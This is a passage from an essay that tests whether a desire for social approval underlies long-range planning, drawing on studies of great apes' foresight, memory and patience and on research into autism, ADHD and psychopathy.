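Chimpanzees have ample opportunity to learn the routine. They fish for termites by the age of three, take years to master the full set of tools, and sometimes get tools from their mothers. Adults and adolescents brought along 85% of their fishing stems and juveniles 61%, while the few infants brought none. A young chimpanzee could learn to carry a stem by copying its mother, without caring about her approval, and would soon get termites as a reward. Habit less easily explains how chimpanzees match the tool to the nest, unless familiar landmarks along the way prompt them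 to pick up a particular tool.

Taï chimpanzees make a similar choice when they crack nuts. They carry a hammer to an anvil, which stays in one place. They prefer a heavy hammer if the anvil is near and a lighter one if it is far, and Musgrave and colleagues cite Boesch and Boesch (1984) as evidence that they choose this way even when the anvil is out of sight. They must therefore take account of a distance they can't see. Again, they are already hungry and need to look ahead only as far as a short walk. They get plenty of practice because they reuse the same hammers and anvils, but the distance keeps changing because other chimpanzees move the hammers.

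### A bed for the coming night

*Wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) exploit tortoises (Kinixys erosa) via percussive technology* describes a possible case of a chimpanzee planning a meal a day ahead. Late one afternoon, an alpha male put a half-eaten tortoise in the fork of a tree, and he fetched it the next day. He may have been saving it, or he may have had enough, put it down somewhere handy and remembered it in the morning.

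If a chimpanzee built a thicker nest on a mild evening because the night would be cold, it would be acting for a future need other than food. Al-Razi, Muhayeyezu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal adaptation and the potential anticipation of overnight weather*, looked for this in Nyungwe, a cool, wet mountain forest in Rwanda. They measured the weather when chimpanzees built their nests and again during the night, then compared how well each set of measurements predicted 14 features of the nest and its site.

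The chimpanzees built thicker and deeper nests on colder nights, and the overnight weather was a better predictor than the evening weather in nine of the 14 comparisons. This result is weak, because if the two sets of measurements were equally good and the comparisons independent, the overnight weather would be the better predictor in at least nine about 21% of the time. Most of the differences that Al-Razi and colleagues describe were also small. One of the largest favored the evening weather, which was much better at predicting which way the slope under the nest faced.

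Evening and overnight temperatures were also closely correlated (r = 0.71), so a chimpanzee that responded to a chilly evening would usually be well prepared for a cold night. It might also respond to changes in humidity or air pressure that tend to come before colder weather. It could respond to these cues by instinct, or because it has slept badly in thin nests before, without any idea of the night ahead. Al-Razi and colleagues say that their results aren't conclusive evidence of anticipation.

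### Natural goals or known histories

Janmaat counted seven studies that tested whether captive chimpanzees plan for a future state, but only one that tested wild chimpanzees. She argues that captive animals may fail because they don't care enough about the task. In one experiment, chimpanzees waited two minutes for a larger portion of food on 70% of trials, and humans on only 20%. The humans were more patient when the reward was money, so their impatience with food doesn't show that they can't wait. A wild chimpanzee looking for fruit in a lean season understands the problem and has a strong reason to use whatever foresight it has.

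But a wild chimpanzee has practised on such problems for years. An experimenter can give every ape ten trials with a straw and ten with a stick, but nobody can give a wild female equal experience of figs and nuts. Field researchers are therefore more likely to mistake a well-learned rule for foresight, while laboratory researchers are more likely to miss real foresight. Many captive apes also arrived with unknown histories, so the contrast isn't absolute. Wild orangutans call out their travel direction hours in advance, which could also be a well-learned rule rather than foresight.

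Observers have reported chimpanzees apparently preparing to throw, to eat and possibly to sleep, a wider range of goals than the tool-saving tests covered. However, these were different chimpanzees, each doing something it had probably done many times before. The main exception is Santino's first heap of hay. To show general planning, a single chimpanzee would have to prepare for several unrelated goals, including some it had never pursued, and an observer in the forest could wait years to see that.

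## Are chimpanzees as good at learning as humans, with weaker social rewards?

If chimpanzees can't plan in general, a weak desire for approval is only one possible reason. Another could be that they don't learn as well as humans. Chimpanzees would match Schmied's imagined animal only if they learned about as well as humans do and were born with a weaker desire for attention, liking and approval.

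### A tie with two-year-olds

Chimpanzees do as well as small children on problems about objects. Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). Ten tasks were about the physical world, and six were social.

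| Average success | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking food when its hiding place moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Getting food with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a solution that someone has demonstrated | 86% | 10% | 7% |
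| Using someone's signals to find food | 84% | 63% | 65% |

Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and that children use these skills to learn the rest of their culture's knowledge. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have done better in both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. This fits Schmied's view, because it means that adults owe much of what looks like raw intelligence to other people.

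But matching two-year-olds doesn't show that chimpanzees learn as well as humans. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so they had four times as long to learn how sticks and hidden food behave. Most of the tasks also measured what the participants could already do, rather than how fast they learned something new. An adult human would find most of the physical tasks trivial. That could be because adults have had more teaching or because humans learn better, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

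The tie also depends on one task, a stick test in which each participant had a single attempt and the chimpanzees did far better. Without it, the children would lead on the physical problems by 73% to 68%. The children did better on the other three tasks about causes, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general. Such an advantage would help with planning, since nothing visible connects a phone call with a cake.

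The chimpanzees' score of 10% for using a demonstrated solution is a bigger problem for the comparison. Schmied's animal has human learning algorithms, so it should be able to watch and copy when there is something to gain. Chimpanzees seem to be less able to learn this way. The human demonstrator may have put them off, but *The Gap is Social* (Tomasello and Moll, 2010) says that apes in earlier research did no better with an ape demonstrator.

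### Blue then yellow, or yellow then blue?

An animal that can't remember which of two events came first will struggle to learn what leads to what. Johan Lind, who simulated the tool-saving tests, is among a group of researchers who think only humans remember such sequences accurately. Stockholm University's *The sense of order distinguishes humans from other animals* (2023) calls this ability necessary for planning.

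*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) pooled 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. Animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, sometimes even after thousands of trials. Ghirlanda and colleagues propose that each light leaves a memory trace that fades. The animal can tell roughly how strong each trace is, but it has no separate record of the order.

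This evidence did not include great apes, so *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) tested four bonobos. A screen showed two colours in succession. The bonobo had to press the left button after one order, such as blue then yellow, and the right button after the reverse order or the same colour twice. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos still performed close to chance. Five university students learned the task in about 22 trials.

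Two of the bonobos also had to remember a single colour and pick it out afterwards. They were right 85% and 88% of the time with no delay, but no better than chance after ten seconds. This seems to conflict with the evidence from the apes that kept a hose for over an hour because it would get them soup. But Lind and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary stimuli such as coloured screens and accept that apes can form other long-term memories, so a chimpanzee could have this weakness and still remember a good fig tree for years.

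The students may also have had an unfair advantage. They had spent their lives reading, counting and following instructions, so they would quickly suspect that the order mattered. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, therefore made the order matter for a physical reason. An experimenter put food and a ball of paper towel into an opaque tube, one after the other. If the paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube and kept the food within reach. Otherwise, the food fell into a box underneath and was lost. The participant could choose the tube or a less attractive reward.

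Three chimpanzees completed 300 test trials, and none had passed by then. The youngest, Masindi, passed after 324 trials. In a second version, the experimenter delivered the food from a separate box, so the order predicted the reward without causing it. No chimpanzee finished that version, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the physical connection helped them.

The physical connection clearly helped most children. Across 239 children aged 3 to 11, the average score was 78% with it and 52% without it. The three-year-olds got little more than half the trials right in either version, and the 11-year-olds did as well without the connection as with it. Adults scored 81% with it and 69% without it.

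Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*. They point out that no chimpanzee passed within 300 trials and that humans learned much faster. They add that a chimpanzee might eventually pass by using fading memory traces. Reindl and colleagues also accept that a large gap remains.

The gap is probably real, but comparing bonobos with students exaggerates how much of it is inborn. The children had only 12 test trials, while the bonobos failed after thousands, so the two results aren't equivalent. Still, if ten-year-olds find an arbitrary sequence hard at first, the students' instant success must be partly due to experience. Schmied's premise is about what humans and chimpanzees could learn from the *same* experience, which no experiment has given them.

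### Credit for an earlier choice

Schmied's argument depends on credit assignment, which Sato, Sakai and Hirata of Kyoto University tested in *State-transition-free reinforcement learning in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. They showed five chimpanzees pairs of letters on a touchscreen. Touching J brought a banana-flavoured pellet at once, and touching Q earned nothing. Touching F also earned a pellet, but the pellet arrived only at the chimpanzee's next choice between F and Q, whichever letter it touched then. The chimpanzee therefore had to credit the pellet to an earlier choice, often several trials before.

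Its choices had no effect on which letters came up next. Q-learning and similar methods pass credit back from each situation to the one that led to it, but here one situation did not lead to another. A learner could instead use an eligibility trace, a fading record of its recent actions. When a reward arrives, every action still on the record gets some credit, and the most recent gets the most. If the record lost 30% of its strength with each trial, a choice made three trials ago would get 34% (0.7³) as much credit as the latest one.

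All five chimpanzees learned to choose J. After at least 1,350 trials each, two of them, Mizuki and Natsuki, had also learned to prefer F to Q. Natsuki may have been lucky. In her first 60 trials, a pellet followed 16 of her 25 choices of F and none of her nine choices of Q, so F would have looked better even to a learner that credited each pellet only to its latest choice. Mizuki didn't have this advantage, since pellets had followed about 30% of her choices of each letter before she learned the difference.

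So at least one chimpanzee seems to have solved a small credit assignment problem without any approval. Sato and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees share this kind of learning with humans to some extent, because people have learned a similar task. But an eligibility trace doesn't explain how either species could connect the phone call to the cake. A trace that fades over a few choices would be gone long before the end of a week, and one that faded slowly enough to last the week would give the sneeze nearly as much credit as the call.

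### When the rattle turns out to be a stone

Chimpanzees look much cleverer when they can reason about hidden food. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments at the Ngamba Island sanctuary. Each chimpanzee got a clue about which box held a piece of apple, chose a box, then got another clue and could change its choice. According to ScienceAlert, seeing the apple counted as strong evidence, and hearing a rattle or seeing crumbs counted as weak evidence. Nautilus reports that there were five experiments, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each.

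The chimpanzees generally kept their first choice if the new evidence was weaker and switched if it was stronger. They also noticed when an earlier clue had lost its value. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a test in which a box rattled and the experimenter then took a stone out of it. The chimpanzees immediately switched to the other box, although nothing new had made it more attractive.

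Chimpanzees also seem to know when they are guessing. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees swap the cup they had chosen for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees swapped more often when they hadn't seen where the food went.

A planner needs this ability when circumstances change. The woman who finds out that the bakery is closed on Saturdays has to drop one belief and keep the rest of her plan. But the chimpanzees only had to work out where a piece of apple was at that moment. The experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from a single observation, despite their slow progress with coloured screens and letters. They don't show that chimpanzees reason as carefully about what will happen next week.

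### Waiting for grapes

Perhaps apes can look ahead but are too impatient to act on what they foresee. Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, offered five chimpanzees and five bonobos a choice between two grape halves now and six later. They adjusted the delay until each ape chose the two options about equally often. That delay averaged 123 seconds for the chimpanzees and 74 seconds for the bonobos. Marmosets and tamarins had waited much less time in similar tests.

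Rosati and colleagues also ran the experiment in which chimpanzees waited two minutes for a larger portion of food far more often than people did. The people did want more food, since they chose the larger portion 78% of the time when both were available immediately. Another group of people chose between 20 cents now and 60 cents in two minutes. They waited on 57% of trials, about three times as often as people had waited for food. In a questionnaire about money, where nobody had to wait, people's answers implied that they would wait up to 172 days for $60 rather than take $20 now.

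This doesn't prove that chimpanzees are more patient than humans. In *Computerized intertemporal choice task in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with/without postreward delay*, Sato, Sakai and Hirata (2021) note that animals find it hard not to reach for the larger of two visible piles, which can look like patience. But when they replaced the food with red squares on a screen, four chimpanzees still preferred the larger reward. The humans may also have had a sensible reason to take the small portion, since the next choice then came sooner. In a later study that Sato and colleagues cite, people waited more often when taking the small portion no longer saved time.

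Even so, impatience can't explain apes' failures at planning in general. In one version of the forked-tube test, the food fell after five seconds, and these chimpanzees would wait two minutes for four extra pieces of grape. In the paddle test, though, an ape had to do something else before touching food right in front of it. Herrmann and colleagues found that children were better than apes at holding back in this way, and that apes with more self-control did better on the physical tasks.

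Chimpanzees can plan more than two minutes ahead. If a chimpanzee values six pieces of food in 123 seconds as much as two now, and discounts at a steady rate, its discount factor is about 0.991 per second. At that rate, soup 70 minutes away would be worth practically nothing. But the two chimpanzees at Furuvik Zoo often passed up a grape for the hose. They could do other things until the soup came, whereas Rosati's chimpanzees had to wait at the table. An animal might dislike waiting and still prepare for something much later.

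Rosati and colleagues suggest that greater patience may have removed an obstacle to planning in apes. It is less clear why humans are most patient about money. Rosati and colleagues mention that people can store money and exchange it for other things. Money is also valuable only because other people will accept it, so wanting it depends on society, though not necessarily on other people's approval.

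### Does approval matter to a chimpanzee?

Chimpanzees are social animals that groom and play with one another, form alliances, and compete for rank. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) cites evidence that females who move to a new group adopt its way of cracking nuts, and that chimpanzees tend to copy influential members of their group. If social reward means any pleasure in company, chimpanzees have plenty of it. Santino also seems to have enjoyed getting a reaction from a crowd.

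Chimpanzees seem to care less about approval than children do. In 2012, Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello tested whether children and chimpanzees behave differently when others can see them. Five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching. Chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a member of their group was watching.

This is the most direct evidence that chimpanzees care less than humans about what others think of them, but it has other explanations. A chimpanzee might want to be liked without realising that others form opinions of it. Or it might know that its companions don't think better of chimpanzees that share, so sharing to impress them would be pointless. The children, by contrast, had grown up with adults who praise children for sharing and scold them for stealing.

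Chimpanzees also pay little attention to disagreement. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues in which participants chose the box that seemed to hold the larger reward. Five-year-olds and apes both looked again if a second view contradicted the first. When a partner pointed to the other box, children tended to look again, but chimpanzees ignored the partner. The children may have looked again because they thought their partner knew something, rather than because they wanted approval. In that case, the difference would again be one of learning as much as reward.

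Children's copying looks more like a wish to fit in. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, including some useless actions. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless actions too. When it was transparent and they could see that those actions had no effect, they mostly left them out. The children copied them in both cases.

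The chimpanzees were more efficient here, but the children's habit would be better for learning long-range plans. Digging a hole for a sapling looks useless to anyone who hasn't seen an orchard mature. A learner who drops every step with no visible effect would soon stop digging, while one who copies faithfully might keep planting until the first trees bear fruit. But the experiment doesn't show why the children copied. They may have wanted to please the adult, or assumed that an adult wouldn't do something for no reason.

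### Goals that two people share

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who worked on several of these studies, thinks human agency grew out of cooperation. He says two people have a joint goal when both are committed to it, take complementary roles and will help each other if necessary. In his 2022 book, which Kling quotes in *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, he calls the ability to form joint goals the foundation of uniquely human agency.

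Chimpanzees sometimes seem to cooperate when they hunt. In the Taï forest, one chases a monkey through the trees, others block its escape, and another waits in ambush. Tomasello and Moll offer a simpler interpretation, in which each chimpanzee takes the best position still free and tries to catch the monkey for itself.

They support this with an experiment on three young, human-raised chimpanzees. The chimpanzees worked well with a person to get food out of a device, but took no interest in games without food. When the person suddenly stopped, none of them tried to get the person to continue. Children of 18 and 24 months enjoyed the games, such as bouncing a ball on a small trampoline, and every child tried at least once to bring the adult back. According to Tomasello's book, a chimpanzee that gets its reward first takes it and leaves, while a young child keeps helping until the partner has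 a reward too.

The indifference to games could mean that chimpanzees enjoy doing things with others less than humans do. But chimpanzees do play with one another, and three animals tested with a human partner are weak evidence about the species.

Tomasello's account resembles Schmied's, since both make human agency depend on other people. But a joint goal differs from a desire for approval. If two people are carrying a table downstairs, each wants it to reach the bottom, and each expects the other to keep hold of it. A partner's expectation like this could also keep someone working towards a distant goal even when nobody offers praise. If Tomasello is right, people could have social support for long plans even if they cared little about being admired.

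### How much could approval explain?

Chimpanzees may well have a weaker desire for approval than humans, but they also differ in other ways that affect learning. They copy less well and probably have more trouble remembering arbitrary sequences. They also lack language, while the children in Herrmann's study had been talking for about a year. Nobody can tell a chimpanzee that the figs across the river ripen after the rains, and it can't remind itself in words to go there. If Vygotsky was right that children learn to plan by talking to themselves, the lack of language alone could explain much of any gap in planning between chimpanzees and humans.

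Schmied could answer that these differences may all come from social reward, with children learning to talk and copy so well because they love the reactions they get, and chimpanzees learning less because they care less. That may be part of the explanation, but children also did much better at using a person's signals to find hidden food. A chimpanzee that wanted the food had a good reason to use those signals, whatever it felt about the person, so the children's advantage there looks more like skill than motivation.

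Schmied's own account also implies that a stronger desire for approval wouldn't be enough to make a chimpanzee plan. He thinks people learn to plan because their groups have come to admire habits that bring benefits later. Gonzalez-Cabrera doubts that apes have social norms, and says there is little evidence that they punish others for wrongs done to a third party. Even if a chimpanzee badly wanted to be admired, other chimpanzees would probably not admire it for preparing for next month.

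## Do less social animals and people plan less?

If social reward makes minds plan, minds that find company and approval less rewarding should plan less. Experimenters can't reduce a person's desire for approval or increase a chimpanzee's, but they can compare species or people who differ in how much they seek company. If the less social species and people also planned less, Schmied's argument would be more plausible.

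Such comparisons test only a graded version of Schmied's claim, though, in which animals with more social reward plan better. Schmied thinks that an animal with too little social reward never plans in general. If chimpanzees and orangutans both have too little, one species could be far more sociable than the other without planning any better.

### Orangutans and chimpanzees on the same tests

Orangutans are the least social great apes. Adult orangutans in Sumatra spend much of their time out of sight of one another, while chimpanzees live in communities. If sociability made apes plan, chimpanzees should plan better than orangutans.

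Orangutans are less social than chimpanzees, but they haven't planned worse in tests of both species. Naong the orangutan saved his hose about as reliably as the two chimpanzees did, and Bräuer and Call found no difference between species when apes made sticks in advance. In the token test by Bourjade and colleagues, the orangutans and bonobos seemed to do better than the chimpanzees. Orangutans did worse than chimpanzees on Herrmann's physical problems, so a general advantage in solving such problems doesn't explain these results.

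In 2014, Völter and Call compared chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and children on a maze in which the participant used a finger to move food down through three levels without letting it fall into a trap. *Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus pygmaeus) and children (Homo sapiens) use stick tools* (Keller and DeLong, 2016) reports that apes under 20 and five-year-old children could plan ahead in the maze, while older apes and four-year-olds couldn't. The decline with age appeared in all three ape species, but there were only two orangutans, one under 20 and one over.

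Keller and DeLong then built a harder maze with seven levels, in which the participant used a stick to push a peanut or a marble. The most difficult versions had a dead end that trapped the peanut or marble and ended the trial. Two of three orangutans avoided the dead ends, and 79% of children aged five to ten solved these versions at the first attempt. However, both mazes take minutes at most, and Schmied would expect even his imagined animal to do well when the reward comes so soon.

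### Calling tonight, travelling tomorrow

Wild orangutans provide evidence over a longer period. Fully grown males with wide cheek pads give loud "long calls" about four times a day, which other orangutans can hear more than a kilometre away. A male faces one direction throughout a call. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) examined whether he later travels that way, using 1,169 calls by 15 males at Suaq Balimbing, a swamp forest in Sumatra.

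For each half hour after a call, they measured the angle between the direction of the call and the direction from the calling place to the male's new position. If calls were unrelated to travel, the angle would average 90°. After the first spontaneous call of the day, the median was 45° an hour later and 59° five hours later, and it stayed significantly below 90° for eight hours. When the male made another spontaneous call, its direction was about 13° closer to his later route than the old call's was, so he seems to have changed his plan and announced the change.

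Forty-one of the spontaneous calls came just before the male settled in his nest for the night, or from the nest itself. These calls predicted his position better than chance until four o'clock the next afternoon, about 22 hours later. At one o'clock, half of his positions were within 50° of the direction of the call, compared with the 28% expected from random travel. The result was much the same when he hadn't called again before nine in the morning, so he didn't need to repeat the call to keep to his direction.

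The figure of 22 hours may overstate the planning horizon, because van Schaik and colleagues measured every position from the place where the male had called. A male who went the right way until ten in the morning and then wandered could still lie in the right direction from that place at four in the afternoon. But wandering of this kind can't easily explain some of the results. On 18 evenings, the male called in a direction more than 45° from the one he had just been travelling in. At seven the next morning, the median angle between the direction of the call and the male's position was 85°, little better than chance, but by one o'clock it had fallen to 37.5°. Males often made a detour first thing in the morning, probably for food, and then went in the direction they had announced. A male who simply kept travelling the way he had been going before the call wouldn't do this.

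The main weakness is that one dominant male gave 30 of the 41 evening calls. Van Schaik and colleagues also ran a separate statistical test for each hour without correcting for the number of tests. General knowledge would be enough to guide the males, though the researchers think the males rely on memories of particular events. A male who knows that fruit is ripening to the south, or that a rival is there, can head south without picturing his arrival, and he would still be planning in the sense used here.

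Other orangutans use the calls. In 13 cases, females that had heard an evening call set off the next morning roughly towards where it had come from, with a median deviation of 30°. In seven cases, males that had heard one ended up a median of 150 metres further away. Females benefit from staying within earshot because other males harass them, and the caller benefits from having potential mates nearby. So although the calling males live mostly alone, their planning has a social purpose.

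### Living alone isn't the same as disliking company

Chimpanzees in the Taï forest prepared for breakfast the evening before, and orangutans, which are less social, seem to plan about as far ahead. This is evidence against a simple link in which more social species plan further ahead.

But the time an animal spends alone is a poor measure of how much it enjoys company. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that orangutans are large, need a lot of energy to climb through the trees, and live on ripe fruit that is scarce and scattered. They may live apart because several orangutans in one tree would soon run out of food. Dunja, who repeatedly took her token to the male next door instead of trading it for banana, may have liked company very much. Scattered food could also favour planning directly, because a wasted journey uses up a lot of an orangutan's energy. If so, scattered food would make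 orangutans both more solitary and better at planning.

The comparison also doesn't test the reward in Schmied's argument. Wanting approval encourages planning only in a group that admires planning, and nobody has shown that orangutans admire it less than chimpanzees do. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect chimpanzees, the more sociable species, to plan better.

The travel calls are a bigger problem for Schmied's claim that general planning needs social reward, since a male orangutan sticks to a plan overnight with no sign that anyone praises him for it. Schmied could answer that choosing a direction of travel is a specialised skill, like a hibernator's hoarding. Van Schaik and colleagues in effect reply that captive orangutans also plan with tools, so their planning isn't tied to a single goal. However, the evidence for each kind of planning comes from different orangutans,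 and no one has shown that the same individual can do both.

### Apes with a human upbringing

Another way to look for a link between social life and planning is to change an animal's social life. Some apes have grown up among people who talked to them, praised them and taught them symbols. They presumably have the same inborn rewards as other apes, but they have had far more exposure to human habits. If people become planners mainly by learning from other people, these apes might plan for more kinds of goals than other apes do.

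One of them was Panzee, the chimpanzee who told people where to find food. The project's designers describe its method in a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding. A chimpanzee watches an experimenter put an object somewhere outdoors. Later, from its indoor cage, it can tell a person who doesn't know about the object what it is and where to look. *What did you choose just now?* says that Menzel's 1999 study found that a symbol-trained chimpanzee could remember a hiding place for 16 hours. According to Lewis (2018), Panzee recalled the places with great accuracy and knew which item was in each.

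This is impressive memory, but it isn't clear that it involved much foresight. The 16 hours passed between the hiding and the report, and once Panzee had a person's attention, she could expect the food fairly soon. She had to understand that the person could fetch something she couldn't reach, which is a useful kind of planning, but it only covers minutes. Her training may also have revealed an ability that other chimpanzees have. A wild chimpanzee that returns to a good fruit tree also remembers where food is, but it has no symbols for telling anyone.

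Evidence about imagination comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned lexigrams (symbols that stand for words) and could answer spoken questions by pointing. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) tested whether he could follow a game of pretence. In one experiment, someone pretended to pour juice between empty containers, and Kanzi correctly identified where the imaginary juice was. Two further experiments repeated the finding in other forms and ruled out the main alternative explanations.

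Pretence matters here because a planner also has to keep an imagined situation apart from the real one. The woman ordering a birthday cake must think about next Saturday's party without expecting guests now. Bastos and Krupenye suggest that the same basic ability supports both pretence and the simulation of possible futures. But Suddendorf and Corballis had already accepted that apes can probably hold an imagined scene in mind. They doubted that apes could invent and compare many such scenes. Kanzi didn't have to do that, because a person set up the pretence for him. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the psychologist Paul Harris points out that two-year-olds routinely start their own pretend games, such as drinking from empty cups, and that the experiments didn't show Kanzi could do the same.

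Kanzi's human upbringing may have given him this ability. Bastos and Krupenye conclude only that it is within the potential of "at least, an enculturated ape", meaning one raised in human culture. Observers have reported chimpanzees and other bonobos playing with imaginary objects, so he may not have been unusual. Kanzi died in March 2025, and Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that the researchers hope to test apes without his upbringing or language training.

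One animal's success can show that something is possible for its species without showing what made it possible. Panzee and Kanzi may have been exceptionally attentive apes whose trainers kept working with them for that reason, and both had years of practice at answering people's questions. To find out whether a human upbringing leads apes to plan more widely, researchers would need to give the same planning tests to similar apes raised with and without one. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that approval was responsible, since a human upbringing also brings language, food rewards and many chances to copy others.

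Existing evidence doesn't suggest that apes need such an upbringing to plan a few hours ahead, since those in the tool-saving tests hadn't learned symbols. That upbringing also doesn't reliably produce human social motives, because the three chimpanzees that took no interest in Tomasello's games had grown up with people too.

### Do autistic people want less approval?

Some psychologists think that autistic people find social contact less rewarding than other people do, and many researchers have given autistic people planning tests. This research doesn't test Schmied's argument, because autistic people aren't examples of the animal he imagines. They grow up with families, language and other people's plans, they vary greatly, and researchers disagree about whether they want company less than other people do.

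*The Social Motivation Theory of Autism* (Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues, 2012) argues that autistic children pay less attention to people from early in life because they find people less rewarding, and so get fewer chances to learn social skills. It cites evidence that autistic children respond less to praise, and that they rate an experimenter's drawing about the same whether or not the experimenter is present. In another study, autistic adults didn't change how much they gave to charity when someone was watching.

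This evidence concerns approval and reputation, so it is more relevant to Schmied's argument than evidence about time spent alone. But Chevallier and colleagues say that attachment to parents and the wish for romantic relationships are typical in autistic people. They also ask whether the theory applies to every autistic person, since some actively seek out company.

Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, reject the theory's starting assumption for three reasons. First, many autistic people say they want to connect with others. They quote Owen Suskind, who says autistic people "want what everyone else wants" but sometimes don't know how to connect. Jaswal and Akhtar acknowledge that other autistic people report less interest in company, and that people can be wrong about their own motives, but they think it perverse to dismiss this testimony.

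Second, behaviour that looks like a lack of interest can have other causes. Some autistic people avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable, or because they can listen better when they look away. Gusii adults in Kenya also look at each other less in conversation than Westerners do, and nobody concludes that they are less sociable. Similarly, with the drawing and the charity, a person may want to be liked but not think that flattery or a donation would achieve it.

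Third, Jaswal and Akhtar argue that social motivation depends partly on how other people respond. If a child's parents and teachers assume that he wants to be left alone, they may talk to him less. He may then stop trying to talk to them, which can harm him and seem to confirm their assumption.

Brain research hasn't settled the dispute. Unruh and Mosconi (2026), in *Reward processing differences in autism*, describe largely inconsistent results. When researchers pooled the data, autistic participants had less activity than others in some reward areas while expecting a social reward, but more in some areas while looking at social images. The differences extended to rewards that aren't social. *Motivation from Agency and Reward in Typical Development and Autism* reports that just over half of the studies support the theory. Some autistic people may therefore have a weaker desire for approval,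 but it would be wrong to assume this of any particular person or group in a planning test.

### What the planning tests measure

*Planning Skills in Autism Spectrum Disorder Across the Lifespan* (Olde Dubbelink and Geurts, 2017) combined 50 studies that compared 1,755 autistic people with 1,642 non-autistic people. The autistic groups did worse on average, and the gap between the average scores was 0.52 times the typical spread of scores within the groups (a measure called Hedges' g). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 30% of autistic people would do better than the average non-autistic person, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

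The real gap is probably smaller, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds a difference. Olde Dubbelink and Geurts estimated that 11 studies with less striking results were missing. Adding them would reduce g to 0.37 and raise the share of autistic people who score above the other group's average to about 36%. Results also varied widely between studies. At one extreme, autistic participants did better by 0.53, and at the other they did worse by 2.27. Age, IQ and the type of test didn't explain the variation.

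Most of the studies used a tower puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves discs one at a time between three pegs, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one, and tries to rebuild the tower on another peg in as few moves as possible. Three discs take at least seven moves, and four take at least 15. The player has to think several moves ahead, but the whole puzzle is in view and takes only minutes. Schmied's argument is about outcomes days or years away, where credit assignment is hard, so it doesn't predict that people who care less about approval will do worse on these puzzles.

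The difficulties also aren't specific to autism. Sadozai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Executive function in children with neurodevelopmental conditions*, combined 180 studies of executive function, a group of abilities that includes planning, working memory and holding back a response. Children with neurodevelopmental conditions did worse than other children overall (g = 0.56), and autistic children and those with ADHD did not differ significantly overall. If a weaker desire for approval caused the planning difficulties in autism, it would be surprising to find such similar difficulties in children with ADHD, which mainly affects attention and impulsiveness.

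People can also plan well and then forget to carry out the plan. Nürnberg and Altgassen (2026), in *Prospective memory and executive functions in adults across the wider autistic spectrum*, asked 30 autistic and 30 other adults to put a coin in a box whenever the experimenter introduced a task with a certain sentence. The autistic group remembered less often, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on the Tower of Hanoi, a planning puzzle. The puzzle was too hard for some participants, and the comparison group had better verbal skills, so neither result is conclusive. Still, somebody who misses an appointment may have planned for it well and may need only a reminder.

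A few researchers have asked about the distant future. *Time and Narrative* reports that autistic adults gave fewer specific events than others did in interviews where they recalled or imagined events from the present day to ten years away. But these interviews measure both episodic foresight and the ability to describe a scene to an interviewer, and a person can save for retirement without being able to describe a particular afternoon in it.

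None of this shows whether people who care less about approval also plan less. Olde Dubbelink and Geurts didn't analyse social motivation, and Unruh and Mosconi say that researchers rarely measure reward and cognitive abilities in the same individuals. Rewards other than approval could also sustain a long project. Many autistic people get great satisfaction from a special interest, such as collecting things or learning everything about a subject. That satisfaction could keep someone working for years whether or not anybody admired the result, as it does for many people who aren't autistic.

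### Callousness and long-term goals

Contrary to Schmied, Byrnes predicts that people with less approval reward would plan more single-mindedly. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says cautiously that sociopaths can be "a bit more like that (in certain ways)". He also notes that the fictional characters who make unconventional plans are almost always villains, though fiction is poor evidence about how callous people live.

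But the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard clinical assessment by the psychologist Robert Hare, includes a lack of realistic long-term goals among its 20 items, along with impulsiveness and irresponsibility. Someone who fits this description is more likely to drift from one scheme to the next than to pursue one for 15 years. This seems to support Schmied, since it suggests that people who care little about others also plan poorly for the distant future.

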